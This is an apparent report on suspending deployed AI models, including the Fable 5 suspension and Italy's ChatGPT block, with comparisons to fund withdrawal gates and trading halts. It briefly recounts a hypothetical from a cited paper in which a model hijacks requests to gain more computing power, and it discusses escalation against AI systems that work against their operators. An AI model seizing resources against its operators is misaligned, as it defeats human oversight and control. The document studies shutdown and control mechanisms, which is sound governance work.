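# Suspending deployed AI models, and how suspension affects exit and competition

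## What it means to suspend a model, and what a rush to exit is

Suspending an AI model means temporarily cutting off access to a model that people already use. Developers sometimes suspend a model voluntarily, after finding a fault or a dangerous ability in it, and sometimes because a regulator or government orders them to. The suspension may apply to all users or only some, in one country or worldwide. Suspension differs from retirement, in which a developer permanently withdraws an old model on a published schedule, and from a release hold, in which a developer keeps a finished or nearly finished model off the market or offers it to only a few users.

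On June 12, 2026, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government issued an export control order, as Chizhik reported in *Frontier model offline by official order* (2026). Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. The order required it to shut out only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after the company and the administration reached what Bove described as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

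Stops like this one raise two practical worries. The first is a rush to exit. Customers, developers or investors who expect a stop may leave before it comes, and each departure may give others a reason to leave. This idea comes from the study of runs on banks and investment funds, and AI governance has no settled term for it. The second worry is that rivals may profit from a stop, which makes every developer less willing to stop.

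### From the developer to the user

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs it. Most people use models without ever handling the file. When a model is hosted, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and other people's software sends requests and receives answers over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API).

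Four parties are involved in deploying and using a model. The developer trains the model and usually serves it. A cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft supplies machines and often sells access to the model through its own service. An operator, which may be a business or a public body, builds a product or workflow on the model, such as a help desk, a coding tool or a system for sorting applications. The user types into the operator's product and may not know which model it uses.

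The developer has the finest control over what to cut. It can bar one account, lower a limit, filter certain answers, swap one version for another or turn the model off everywhere. A cloud company has less precise control, according to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how developers could respond when a released model proves dangerous. The company may be able to remove a model from its machines altogether, if its contract and technical permissions allow, but it generally cannot restrict particular features. An operator can disconnect its own product or point it at another model without affecting anyone else. The user can only stop using the product.

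When a developer suspends a model, everyone who gets it through another company therefore loses access too. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a trade account rather than an official one, describes Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot all losing Fable 5 at the same moment, with running sessions failing and new requests going to a fallback. According to *Fable’s return and fallout*, Anthropic restored access through its own products first and through the three big clouds soon after. Operators who had bought the model through a cloud company were thus out of service longer than those who had bought it directly.

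Open-weight models break this chain because anyone can download the published weights, and a downloaded copy keeps running whatever the developer later decides. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Cloud companies offer a partial exception. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and most large deployments use rented machines, so a cloud company can work out who is running a dangerous copy and turn those machines off. This doesn't work for a copy on a private computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, finds no shared point at which anyone could monitor such a copy, and relies instead on controls over the chips themselves.

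An operator worried about suspension can leave for an open-weight model, since nobody can revoke a copy the operator holds. Open weights also make advance notice nearly useless as a safety measure, because a developer who announced that it would take its weights offline in a week would probably cause a burst of downloads before then.

### Five kinds of limit

O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions that a developer can place on a model after release "deployment corrections", and sort them into five kinds. They present these as tools that developers can combine, though they list them roughly from the mildest for the general public to the most severe.

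The mildest form of suspension limits who can use a model. A developer can blocklist people who have misused it, or keep an allowlist of those who may continue using it when everyone else loses access. Anthropic took the second approach with Mythos 5, restoring it for a set of US organisations after the government approved this on June 26. Fable 5 returned to the public several days later.

The developer can also limit how often a model is used by capping the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications. In an invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and users discover that agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task) now work properly. Many businesses adopt them. Then journalists find that opposition forces have used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back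 the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on a prepared list. It spends several months identifying the culprits and tightening its checks, then lifts the cap again.

Limits on capabilities or features change what the model will do. The developer can filter dangerous outputs, stop letting customers retrain the model on their own data, or shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reported that when Fable 5 returned, requests blocked by its safeguards went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Restrictions that look small can still do damage. A shorter context window, for instance, breaks every prompt longer than the new limit.

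Limits on uses forbid certain applications without changing the model. A developer might prohibit applications where failure could injure people, such as self-driving cars, and ban customers who ignore the rule. To enforce this, the developer has to know who its customers are and what they do, which is hard when people use the model through an operator's product. For a company whose whole business is the forbidden use, the rule has the same effect as shutting the model down.

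The last kind is full shutdown, which can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until an independent reviewer approves. Destruction is permanent, so it goes beyond suspension. *Deployment corrections* gives another hypothetical example, in which a model is shut down in stages. The model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. Once the share of bad answers passes 3 per cent, an automatic rule closes the API to all but a few essential customers, who continue to see the fault. By five in the morning the security team concludes that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without seeking further approval. The team later discovers that the model itself had hijacked the requests to obtain more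 computing power.

Suspending the model that night requires both a technical switch and a person with the authority to use it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this authority to that of workers on a Toyota production line, any of whom may pull a cord to stop the line. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers far larger disasters, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, but its distinction between accidents and AI systems that work against their operators is useful here too. Accidents call for circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in share trading. An AI system that works against its operators calls for escalation, in which people authorise each harsher step and keep it in force until they have dealt with the threat.

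Rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. It is more restrictive than limiting features but less restrictive than a full shutdown, because users lose whatever was new but keep a service. It helps only if the newer version introduced the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for shutting down earlier versions too when nobody yet knows whether going back would solve the problem.

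A fallback is whatever takes over when the model stops, such as an older model, a competitor's model, ordinary software, or a person with a telephone. Unlike the five kinds of limit, it restricts nobody. It can accompany any of them, and it often matters more to the operator than the limit does. Writing about Fable 5, Chizhik says that whether such a removal becomes an outage or a smooth switch depends on the operator's own architecture. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their safety-critical customers to agree on the fallback beforehand and write it into the contract, along with the developer's right to impose the restriction.

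### What the platforms offer

Ansari checked twenty mechanisms for governing models in use against vendor documentation published by May 22, 2026. The survey covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon Bedrock. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure on the ground that its OpenAI service largely repackages OpenAI's. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including the three that relate to suspension, rest on technology already in commercial use.

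Access control is the most mature. All four vendors can grant or revoke access for a whole organisation, for a project or role within it, or in some cases for a single key. Rate limits are nearly as developed, and the vendors publish them. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000. A vendor can throttle a customer just by changing a figure in a system it already runs for billing and capacity.

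Ansari calls the third mechanism the off-switch. It consists of documented procedures for slowing access after misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and closing down the platform in a catastrophe. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker. Anthropic's usage policy sets out an escalation from throttling to suspension to termination. OpenAI promises notice by email and on a public page before it retires a model. Amazon and Google use their cloud businesses' ordinary retirement procedures, and Google adds special terms, including revocation, for some of the strongest models. Ansari's table shows that two of the three closely studied vendors have the off-switch, while the text says that all four offer it in part. Nobody sells rollback in this sense as a finished product, but Ansari thinks vendors could assemble it from tools they have.

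Escalation applies to customers who misbehave, and retirement applies to old models. Neither procedure covers the sudden removal of a current model from customers who have done nothing wrong. The definition of the off-switch includes closing a platform in a catastrophe, but Ansari cites no vendor document that provides for it. Three weeks after the date of those documents, Anthropic had to carry out a sudden removal of this kind.

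Ansari also assumes in the ratings that the vendor cooperates. Ansari rates the off-switch and most of the other mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs models on its own machines. Somebody skilled enough to retrain a model can remove its built-in restraints, though the vendor can still close that person's account.

### Why a stop costs more with time

Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output had become abusive. Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because its output included made-up information. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases to show that shutdowns are not rare, but say they are poor guides to future shutdowns because few people had built anything on either model.

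The longer a model stays in service, the more operators build on it. They write prompts that suit its quirks, test their software against its answers, train staff and drop the manual processes it replaced. Suspending it in the first week inconveniences them, but a suspension in the second year may break their products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The developer faces lost revenue, a damaged reputation and perhaps lawsuits if its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw the model, so it sets a higher threshold for suspension. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependency to worsen as models spread into more sensitive work, with customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators pressing the developer to keep the model running. A contract that promises minimum uptime also gives the developer a reason to restart a model before fixing it, which is why the paper recommends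 exceptions for emergencies.

This is a forecast based on a plausible mechanism. Nobody has measured how much longer a developer takes to suspend a model for each month it has been in use. The speed of the Fable 5 shutdown doesn't test the forecast, because the model was three days old and the government had given an order.

Suspending a model can also disrupt working habits that no contract covers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who objected to the loss of a particular model, argues that the ways of working people develop around one model may not carry over to another that nominally does the same job. For such users, a fallback can meet every technical requirement and still be a loss. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that a naive shutdown could seriously disrupt the services that rely on a model, and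 they list reducing that disruption among the field's unsolved problems.

Gruetzemacher describes extreme dependence, where people have relied on AI systems for so long that they can no longer agree to switch them off. The same paper also suggests a way out, since officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know it will do only manageable harm. A good fallback therefore protects the operator and also makes a shutdown more likely. I expect operators to notice only the first benefit when they buy one.

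### What counts as a rush to exit

A rush to exit happens when people leave early because they expect others to leave or access to close, and their leaving gives others more reason to go. An operator that switches suppliers once its model is suspended, or signs a second contract as a precaution, is not part of a rush unless such departures encourage more departures.

Three groups might rush, and they would do it differently.

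O'Brien and colleagues expect some customers to move to competitors after a shutdown, especially a long one, but they present this as a risk to plan for and give no figures. It is also unclear why one customer's departure would lead others to leave. Bank depositors compete for a limited pot of cash, whereas a customer who leaves a hosted model takes nothing from those who stay and may even free some capacity. One departure could prompt others only indirectly, because falling revenue might lead the developer to drop the model, or because customers who switch late might find that the rival has no capacity left.

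The limited evidence on software suggests that customers are more likely to leave too late than too early. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications that used models their developers had since retired, cites earlier research in which Java programmers largely ignored warnings that a component was being phased out, and mostly never replaced it. The study also offers what it calls the first empirical estimate of how likely, and how late, forced migration between models is. Retirement threatens customers less than suspension does, because it comes with a date. Still, dependence on a model makes it hard for customers to leave, just as it holds back the developer, so anyone who claims there was a rush to exit has to explain why customers left anyway.

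A developer that expects a regulator to block its model could withdraw from the country first, or never launch there. Other developers might follow if they take this as a sign that the rules are unworkable, or stay if they see a chance to win the customers it gave up.

Investors might sell. This is the closest parallel to a run on a fund, because each sale can lower the price for those who have not yet sold. *When the Model Retires* notes that investors already describe dependence on a single model provider as a risk to a company's value, but have not measured the risk.

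Evidence about one of these groups is weak evidence about the others. A fall in a developer's valuation does not show that its customers have left, and a developer can leave a country where its product is still gaining users.

A stop can also cause the opposite of a rush to exit, in which a rival hurries its release because a competitor has stopped. O'Brien and colleagues describe the incentive, noting that the cautious firm bears the cost of withdrawing its model while less cautious firms move ahead. The same stop can cause both pressures, but they need different remedies. Notice and a decent fallback may calm customers but do nothing to restrain a competitor, which will slow down only under an agreement or rule that also binds the others.

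### Seven questions to ask of any stop

We can use seven questions to compare a regulator's order to suspend a model with a developer's own decision to suspend one, and to tell a rush to exit from an ordinary loss of customers.

1. Who ordered the stop? A developer who acts alone can reverse itself the same day. After an outside order, somebody else decides when the model returns.
2. What did the stop cut off: some users, a feature, a country or the whole model?
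3. How much notice did users get? Notice gives operators time to prepare, and also time to leave.
4. What could users fall back on, and had anyone arranged it beforehand?
5. What did the developer have to show or change before restart? Where nobody has stated a condition, operators cannot judge how long to wait.
6. Who left, and when? Departures before a stop point towards a rush, if others then followed. Departures during it may only reflect the lack of a working product.
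7. What did rivals do? They may have taken the customers, brought a release forward, carried on as before or stopped as well.

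## Withdrawal gates and trading halts in finance

Investment funds and stock exchanges have used suspensions for decades, and economists have measured how people behaved when they expected one. A fund can impose a gate, which temporarily bars withdrawals. An exchange can call a trading halt, or circuit breaker, which stops buying and selling for a few minutes or the rest of the day. Regulators introduced both tools to interrupt panics, but either can start one, because people who expect a suspension have a reason to withdraw or sell before it begins.

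### Why the power to close can cause a run

The case for gates goes back to a model of bank runs that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot call the loans back quickly. Depositors who fear that others will withdraw therefore withdraw too, and the bank can fail even if its loans were sound. If the bank can stop paying out once it has met the ordinary demand for cash, depositors who don't need their money yet know that enough will remain for them, so they have no reason to withdraw early. In the model, the power to suspend withdrawals prevents the run, and the bank never has to use it. This result depends on the bank knowing how much cash its depositors really need.

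*Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Marco Cipriani, Antoine Martin, Patrick McCabe and Bruno Parigi, 2014) shows that a fund's power to suspend withdrawals can itself cause a run. In the paper's model, some investors hear early that a fund's assets may have lost value, and find out only later whether they have. If the fund cannot close, these investors may prefer to wait, since they can still withdraw once they know. If it can close, the gate might already be shut by the time they learn of a loss, so they withdraw while the news is still uncertain, even in cases where it would have turned out to be good. The paper also shows that a fund looking after only its own investors can be right to impose the gate once a crisis has arrived, which gives investors good reason to expect that it will.

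An example with invented numbers shows the trap. A customer loses 2 by leaving early and 10 if caught by a closure. The chance of closure is 0.1 if nobody else leaves and 0.3 if everybody else does. A customer with a fallback loses only 4 in a closure.

| Expected loss | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Leave early | 2 | 2 |
| Stay, no fallback | 1 | 3 |
| Stay, with fallback | 0.4 | 1.2 |

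Without the fallback, a customer does best to stay if the others stay (losing 1 rather than 2) and to leave if the others leave (losing 2 rather than 3). Either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what customers expect each other to do. If the chance of closure rises in proportion to the number leaving, leaving becomes the better choice once more than half have left. A run leaves everyone worse off, because each customer loses 2 by leaving but would have lost only 1 on average if everyone had stayed.

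The fallback prevents the run without making closure less likely. Even if everybody else leaves, staying has an expected cost of 0.3 times 4, or 1.2, which is less than the 2 it costs to leave. Any fallback that brings the loss under about 6.7 would also prevent the run. A charge of 1.5 on every departure would work too, because it would raise the cost of leaving to 3.5, but it would have to apply from the first day. If the charge starts only once many people have left, everyone has a reason to leave before it starts.

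### Gates on money market funds

A money market fund holds spare cash for companies, pension schemes and households, lends it out for short periods, and lets them withdraw it on any day. Government funds lend to the state, while prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies, and those loans can be very hard to sell in a crisis. In 2008 one prime fund lost money when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and could no longer pay investors a full dollar a share. Investors then rushed to withdraw from prime funds generally.

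The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with two sets of reforms, the second of which created the gates. The rule that the SEC (2014) adopted applied when a fund's weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, government debt and anything else that would turn into cash within a week, fell below 30 per cent of its total assets. The fund's board could then suspend withdrawals for up to 10 business days in any 90-day period, or charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on every withdrawal. Below 10 per cent, a 1 per cent fee became the default. The rule also required each fund to publish its liquid assets on its website every day, so investors could see when it was nearing a threshold.

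The regulators knew that gates might backfire. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, listed changes to the original proposal that she expected to reduce "pre-emptive run risk", according to *SEC Meets on Money Market Fund Reform*, a summary by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms. The final version let boards act while more liquid assets remained, and it replaced strict triggers with board discretion. Neither change seems likely to reassure nervous investors much, because a fund losing liquid assets would reach the higher threshold sooner and investors could not be sure what its board would do. Kara Stein, another commissioner, warned that investors would rush to redeem as the chance of a gate rose, and that a run on one fund could spread to others. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule, which took effect in October 2016.

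### March 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic tested withdrawal gates. In the two weeks from March 9, 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion, about 30 per cent of total holdings, from institutional prime funds, which are sold to companies and other large holders.

In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) at the Federal Reserve Board examined whether the gates had made the run worse. They compared each fund's daily flows with the latest liquidity figure that its investors could see. In the month before the crisis, the figure made no difference to withdrawals. During the crisis, a fund whose liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower lost about 0.9 per cent more of its assets each day, roughly a third of the average daily outflow. The effect grew as funds neared the threshold that allowed gates. The extra withdrawals associated with the same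 drop were about a third larger for funds with liquid assets under 40 per cent than for funds above 50 per cent.

Low liquidity is a good reason to leave a fund whether or not it has a gate, so the harder task was to separate the effect of the gate from the effect of low liquidity. The rule also made funds publish their daily liquid assets, the share they could turn into cash overnight. An investor worried only about getting paid should have cared about this number at least as much as the weekly one, yet it had no measurable effect on withdrawals, and only the weekly number could trigger a gate. Li and colleagues also examined 2008, when prime funds lost a similar share of their assets in a similar time but had no gates. The link between liquidity and withdrawals was then about a seventh as strong, and it did not strengthen as funds' liquidity approached 30 per cent.

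The comparison with 2008 is weaker than it looks because the official weekly measure did not exist then. Li and colleagues had to reconstruct it from funds' holdings, and investors had no daily figure to react to. They acknowledge that daily publication may have amplified the fear of gates. The comparison between weekly and daily liquid assets within 2020 is better evidence, because funds published both. The result also held when they checked the riskiness of the funds' loans, changes in share prices and the sophistication of investors.

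No US prime fund used its gate that month. Only one, Northern Institutional Prime Obligations Portfolio, fell below 30 per cent, and its board imposed neither a gate nor a fee. Investors still kept withdrawing money because a suspension was possible, and in July the fund decided to shut down.

The threshold also changed how fund managers behaved. Funds hold liquid assets to spend in a crisis, but spending them would have moved a fund closer to the threshold. Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), a law firm summarising the SEC's reasoning, notes that managers had an incentive to sell illiquid assets instead, possibly at poor prices, to keep the weekly figure up.

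Government funds, the obvious refuge, took in a record $838 billion in March, according to the SEC's final rule in the Federal Register (2023). That is more than eight times what institutional prime funds lost, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere, in a general flight to safety. The rule also lists causes of the withdrawals unrelated to gates, including fear of a recession and a need for cash. The gates probably worsened a run that the pandemic had started.

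The run ended after the Federal Reserve gave the funds another way to raise cash. On March 18 it announced a scheme to lend banks the money to buy assets from the funds, so that the funds could pay investors without draining their liquid assets. Institutional prime funds still lost another 11 per cent of their assets in the three business days before the scheme opened, perhaps because investors did not yet know which assets it would cover. The outflows stopped once it opened on March 23. Comparable dollar funds based abroad, which could not use the scheme, recovered more slowly, so Li and colleagues credit the scheme and not just the general improvement in markets.

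### Removing the gates

The SEC (2023) abolished the gates in July 2023, along with the fee tied to weekly liquid assets. A fund may still stop withdrawals while it winds up, as Mondaq explains, but it will not reopen afterwards. The new rule requires funds to hold more liquid assets, with weekly liquid assets making up at least 50 per cent of the total. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must also charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of their assets, so that investors who leave in a rush cover the cost of their withdrawals.

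Redemption fees can also prompt the runs they are meant to prevent. *Preventing Runs with Redemption Fees* (Huang and Keister, 2023) models a fee that begins when a fund's liquid assets fall below a threshold, and finds that it often prompts a run before it takes effect. The paper also examines fees that depend on current withdrawals and apply even in normal times, which leave investors no fee-free period in which to rush out. The SEC's fee depends on current withdrawals but applies only above a threshold, so an investor who expects heavy withdrawals tomorrow may still gain by leaving today.

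Kiss, Rosa García and Voellmy (2025), in *Redemption Fees and Gates in the Lab*, ran experiments in which participants could withdraw before any restriction took effect. The journal version reports that gates did not make participants less likely to run. Fees helped, but only slightly and after some time. On this evidence, gates are ineffective, which is a milder criticism than Li and colleagues make. However, company treasurers with payrolls to meet might fear a closed fund much more than the participants did.

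### Circuit breakers on stock markets

China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets on January 4, 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 per cent from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 per cent, it stopped for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first day and again on January 7, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. On both days, the index reached the 7 per cent limit within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator dropped the rule on the evening of January 7.

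*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how the prospect of a trading halt can make prices more likely to fall far enough to trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. In the paper's model, two groups of traders disagree about a company's prospects. The optimists borrow money to hold more shares than they could otherwise afford. While the market is open, they can sell if the price moves against them, but they can't during a halt. They therefore cut their borrowing before the halt, which leaves the pessimists to set the price. Traders who expect this pay less for the shares beforehand. As a result, prices swing more widely near the threshold for a halt and are more likely to fall to it than if no halt were possible.

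The magnet effect requires only that each sale moves the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, and that investors want to sell before trading stops. They don't need to share a pot of cash. China's two thresholds were so close together that investors took the first halt as a warning of the second. But the Chinese episode cannot prove the theory, because share prices might have fallen steeply under any rule. The currency was weakening that week, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

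There is still a decent case for halts, because a pause gives buyers time to find out why prices are falling and to bring money in. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. According to the joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, an automatic mechanism in Chicago paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. In March 2020, US exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days after falls of 7 per cent. The market did not reach the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of those days, so the Chinese pattern did not recur, though we can't know what would have happened without the halts.

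These design differences seem to matter. A trader who doesn't sell before a halt in New York waits 15 minutes, whereas an investor behind a fund's gate could have waited two weeks. In the earlier example, a short halt reduces the harm of being caught in it.

### Halting AI agents that trade

Language models now trade shares for retail investors, reading prices and news and then placing orders. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) began by testing how three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, would handle a holding of 300 shares. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold all the shares every time they saw a single unsourced headline about an accounting investigation, and OpenAI's did so in 77 per cent of cases.

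The researchers then put between 0 and 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for one share worth $100, alongside ordinary traders who bought when it was cheap. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The market received one of three shocks:

- a fake headline, which alone lowered the price by 0.1 per cent;
- a large sale over ten minutes, which alone lowered it by 2.6 per cent;
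- a larger and faster sale, modelled on 2010, which alone lowered it by 9.2 per cent.

A flash crash meant a price at least 5 per cent below the true value. With agents following DeepSeek's decisions, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 92 per cent with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Together the agents owned few shares, but each sold its whole holding in a single order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes. In the 2010-style shock, 400 such agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

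The trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares of individual large companies never started in 300 runs of the headline shock with 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the current price with the average of the previous five minutes, and the agents' selling lowered that average too. Two controls outside the language model worked much better. One froze new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall, and the other stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. With both controls and 400 agents, the deepest fall after the headline averaged 1.1 per cent instead of roughly 9.6 per cent, and the agents no longer worsened the other two shocks.

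Wang and Saxena argue that a loss limit should stop an agent from trading, not make it sell. They tested the usual alternative, a stop-loss, which automatically sells a holding once its loss reaches a set level, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of forced sales lowered the price and pushed more agents past their limits, whereas agents that only stopped trading would not have added to the fall.

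A drawback of freezing orders is that it can also stop agents when there is no shock. In a quiet hour, the freeze stopped 400 agents an average of 0.6 times if they followed DeepSeek's decisions and 2.4 times if they followed Google's. But being unable to sell did not hurt the simulated investors. When the share's true value dropped by 8 per cent, uncontrolled agents sold so much that the price fell below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 points worse off than if they had held on. With both controls, the price finished within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

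The crash rates depend on agents acting together in a fairly thin market. When each agent followed its own timetable, with decisions one to ten minutes apart, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of headline runs, though 600 still did so in 97 per cent. A more important limit for the question of early exit is that the models received prices, news and details of their holding, but no warning that trading might stop, so they could not try to sell ahead of a freeze. The simulations therefore show that a freeze works once it begins, but not whether agents that knew a freeze was possible would produce a magnet effect.

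Similar ideas appear in plans for markets where AI agents buy services from each other. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, want the rules of such markets to prevent runaway dynamics, so that safety does not depend on each agent behaving well. A tiered circuit breaker would fit this aim. It could slow trading first, then pause the affected agents, and close the market only as a last resort. However, someone has to be in charge of the circuit breaker, and on the open internet nobody could call a halt for every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that one organisation can control all the agents it runs itself, but that agents meeting on the open internet have no central authority over them.

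### How far the comparison reaches AI services

Withdrawals from a fund make a gate more likely, but customers who cancel contracts with an AI developer do not make a model fault or a government order more likely. The chance of closure in the earlier example should therefore stay fixed however many customers leave. If it is 0.1, every customer stays. If it is 0.3, every customer without a fallback leaves, and each would have left even if all the others had stayed. These customers decide separately, based on the same news, so reassuring them about each other would not change their decisions, although their leaving in the same week may look exactly like a run from outside.

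Leaving early helps a customer only if substitutes are short of capacity or moving takes time. Scarce capacity can bring back a true rush. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of suspension is 0.25 whatever customers do. A customer caught by it loses 4 if a rival has room, but 10 if earlier leavers have filled the rival's machines. Moving early still means a loss of 2. The average loss from waiting is 1 if others stay and 2.5 if they leave, so a customer does better to leave early only if others do. The remedy is spare capacity or a place reserved by contract. Better news about the suspended model would help only if it lowered the chance of suspension.

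An operator that needs six weeks to move its product has reason to start before a suspension, whether or not other operators are moving. One operator's move gives the others more reason to move only if they compete for the same scarce help, such as engineers who know the rival's system.

A company treasurer can move cash from a prime fund to a government fund the same day, at close to its full value. An operator that depends on a model cannot leave as easily, so it will tolerate a greater risk of suspension before switching. But the operator can keep a second supplier ready while still using the first, whereas the treasurer cannot hold the same dollar in two funds.

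Customers of AI services also have no equivalent of the weekly liquidity figure, which is published every day and has a known lower threshold. Triggers written into law could create some sort of public threshold, but customers leaving a model would not cause it to cross that threshold.

If a restriction is triggered by heavy use, customers might bring it on by staying. Suppose a developer is likely to cap usage when demand exceeds its computing capacity. Customers who expect the cap may rush to run their largest jobs first, and the extra load brings the cap forward. This resembles the magnet effect more than a fund run, because customers rush to use the service rather than leave it.

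The lesson about fallbacks applies best to hosted models, because it doesn't depend on how customers affect each other. A customer who can bear the losses can wait, whether in a fund or on a hosted model. But investors kept leaving prime funds for three business days after the Federal Reserve promised its scheme, and stopped only once the scheme was open and they knew what it covered. An operator has similar reason to discount a fallback that exists only in a contract, especially if it has never run its own product on the replacement.

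## National blocks of ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Southeast Asia

In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Economists later measured how Italian programmers, companies and investors fared. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok after users made sexualised images of real people with it. Users had almost no warning in either case, so few could have left early. But the two cases show what people do once they lose access, and whether one regulator's block leads others to act.

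### The Italian order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante's president issued an urgent order against OpenAI.

In a press release reprinted by VareseNews (2023), the Garante announced an immediate, temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

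OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and had 20 days to report on its steps to comply with the order. The order did not tell internet providers to block anything, but OpenAI could hardly obey it and keep serving Italy, because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would defer to the Italian government but expected to comply with all privacy laws. Unlike the suspension of Fable 5, which was worldwide, the block affected only Italy, because OpenAI could tell roughly where users were from their internet addresses.

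OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5 and asked it to lift the limit. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30, and the limit would cease to apply as soon as it did. Those seven required OpenAI to:

- explain how it used personal data for training, and show this notice to Italian users when they registered or first came back;
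- let people in Italy object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and have false information about them corrected or, where that was technically impossible, erased;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- ask every user in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

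The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

To bring ChatGPT back, OpenAI needed new notices, forms and an age question, which it could produce in under three weeks. It did not need to retrain the model. ChatGPT returned on April 28, two days ahead of the deadline, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported. Although the block covered only Italy, OpenAI gave the additional information to users and non-users across Europe, and in some cases beyond, according to the Garante's statement, carried by ANSA (2023).

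The Garante continued its inquiry, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI had changed its service within a month of the urgent order, almost three years before the ruling. A developer that wants its users back can't wait that long for a court to settle the law.

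### Italian programmers after the block

The block made a good natural experiment because it suddenly cut off users in Italy but not those in neighbouring countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France.

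In the first two business days, users who listed a company or other organisation saw their daily chance of releasing a new version of a program fall by about half, compared with similar users abroad. This was a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 per cent. Broader counts of these users' activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation were unaffected. The difference in releases was no longer significant over the next three business days in the data.

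A year later the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a very different result. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They looked mainly at whether a user recorded any productive activity on a given day, and found no significant effect overall. Italian users did become less likely to close issues, which are reported faults or requests for changes, but they seldom closed any on a given day even before the block.

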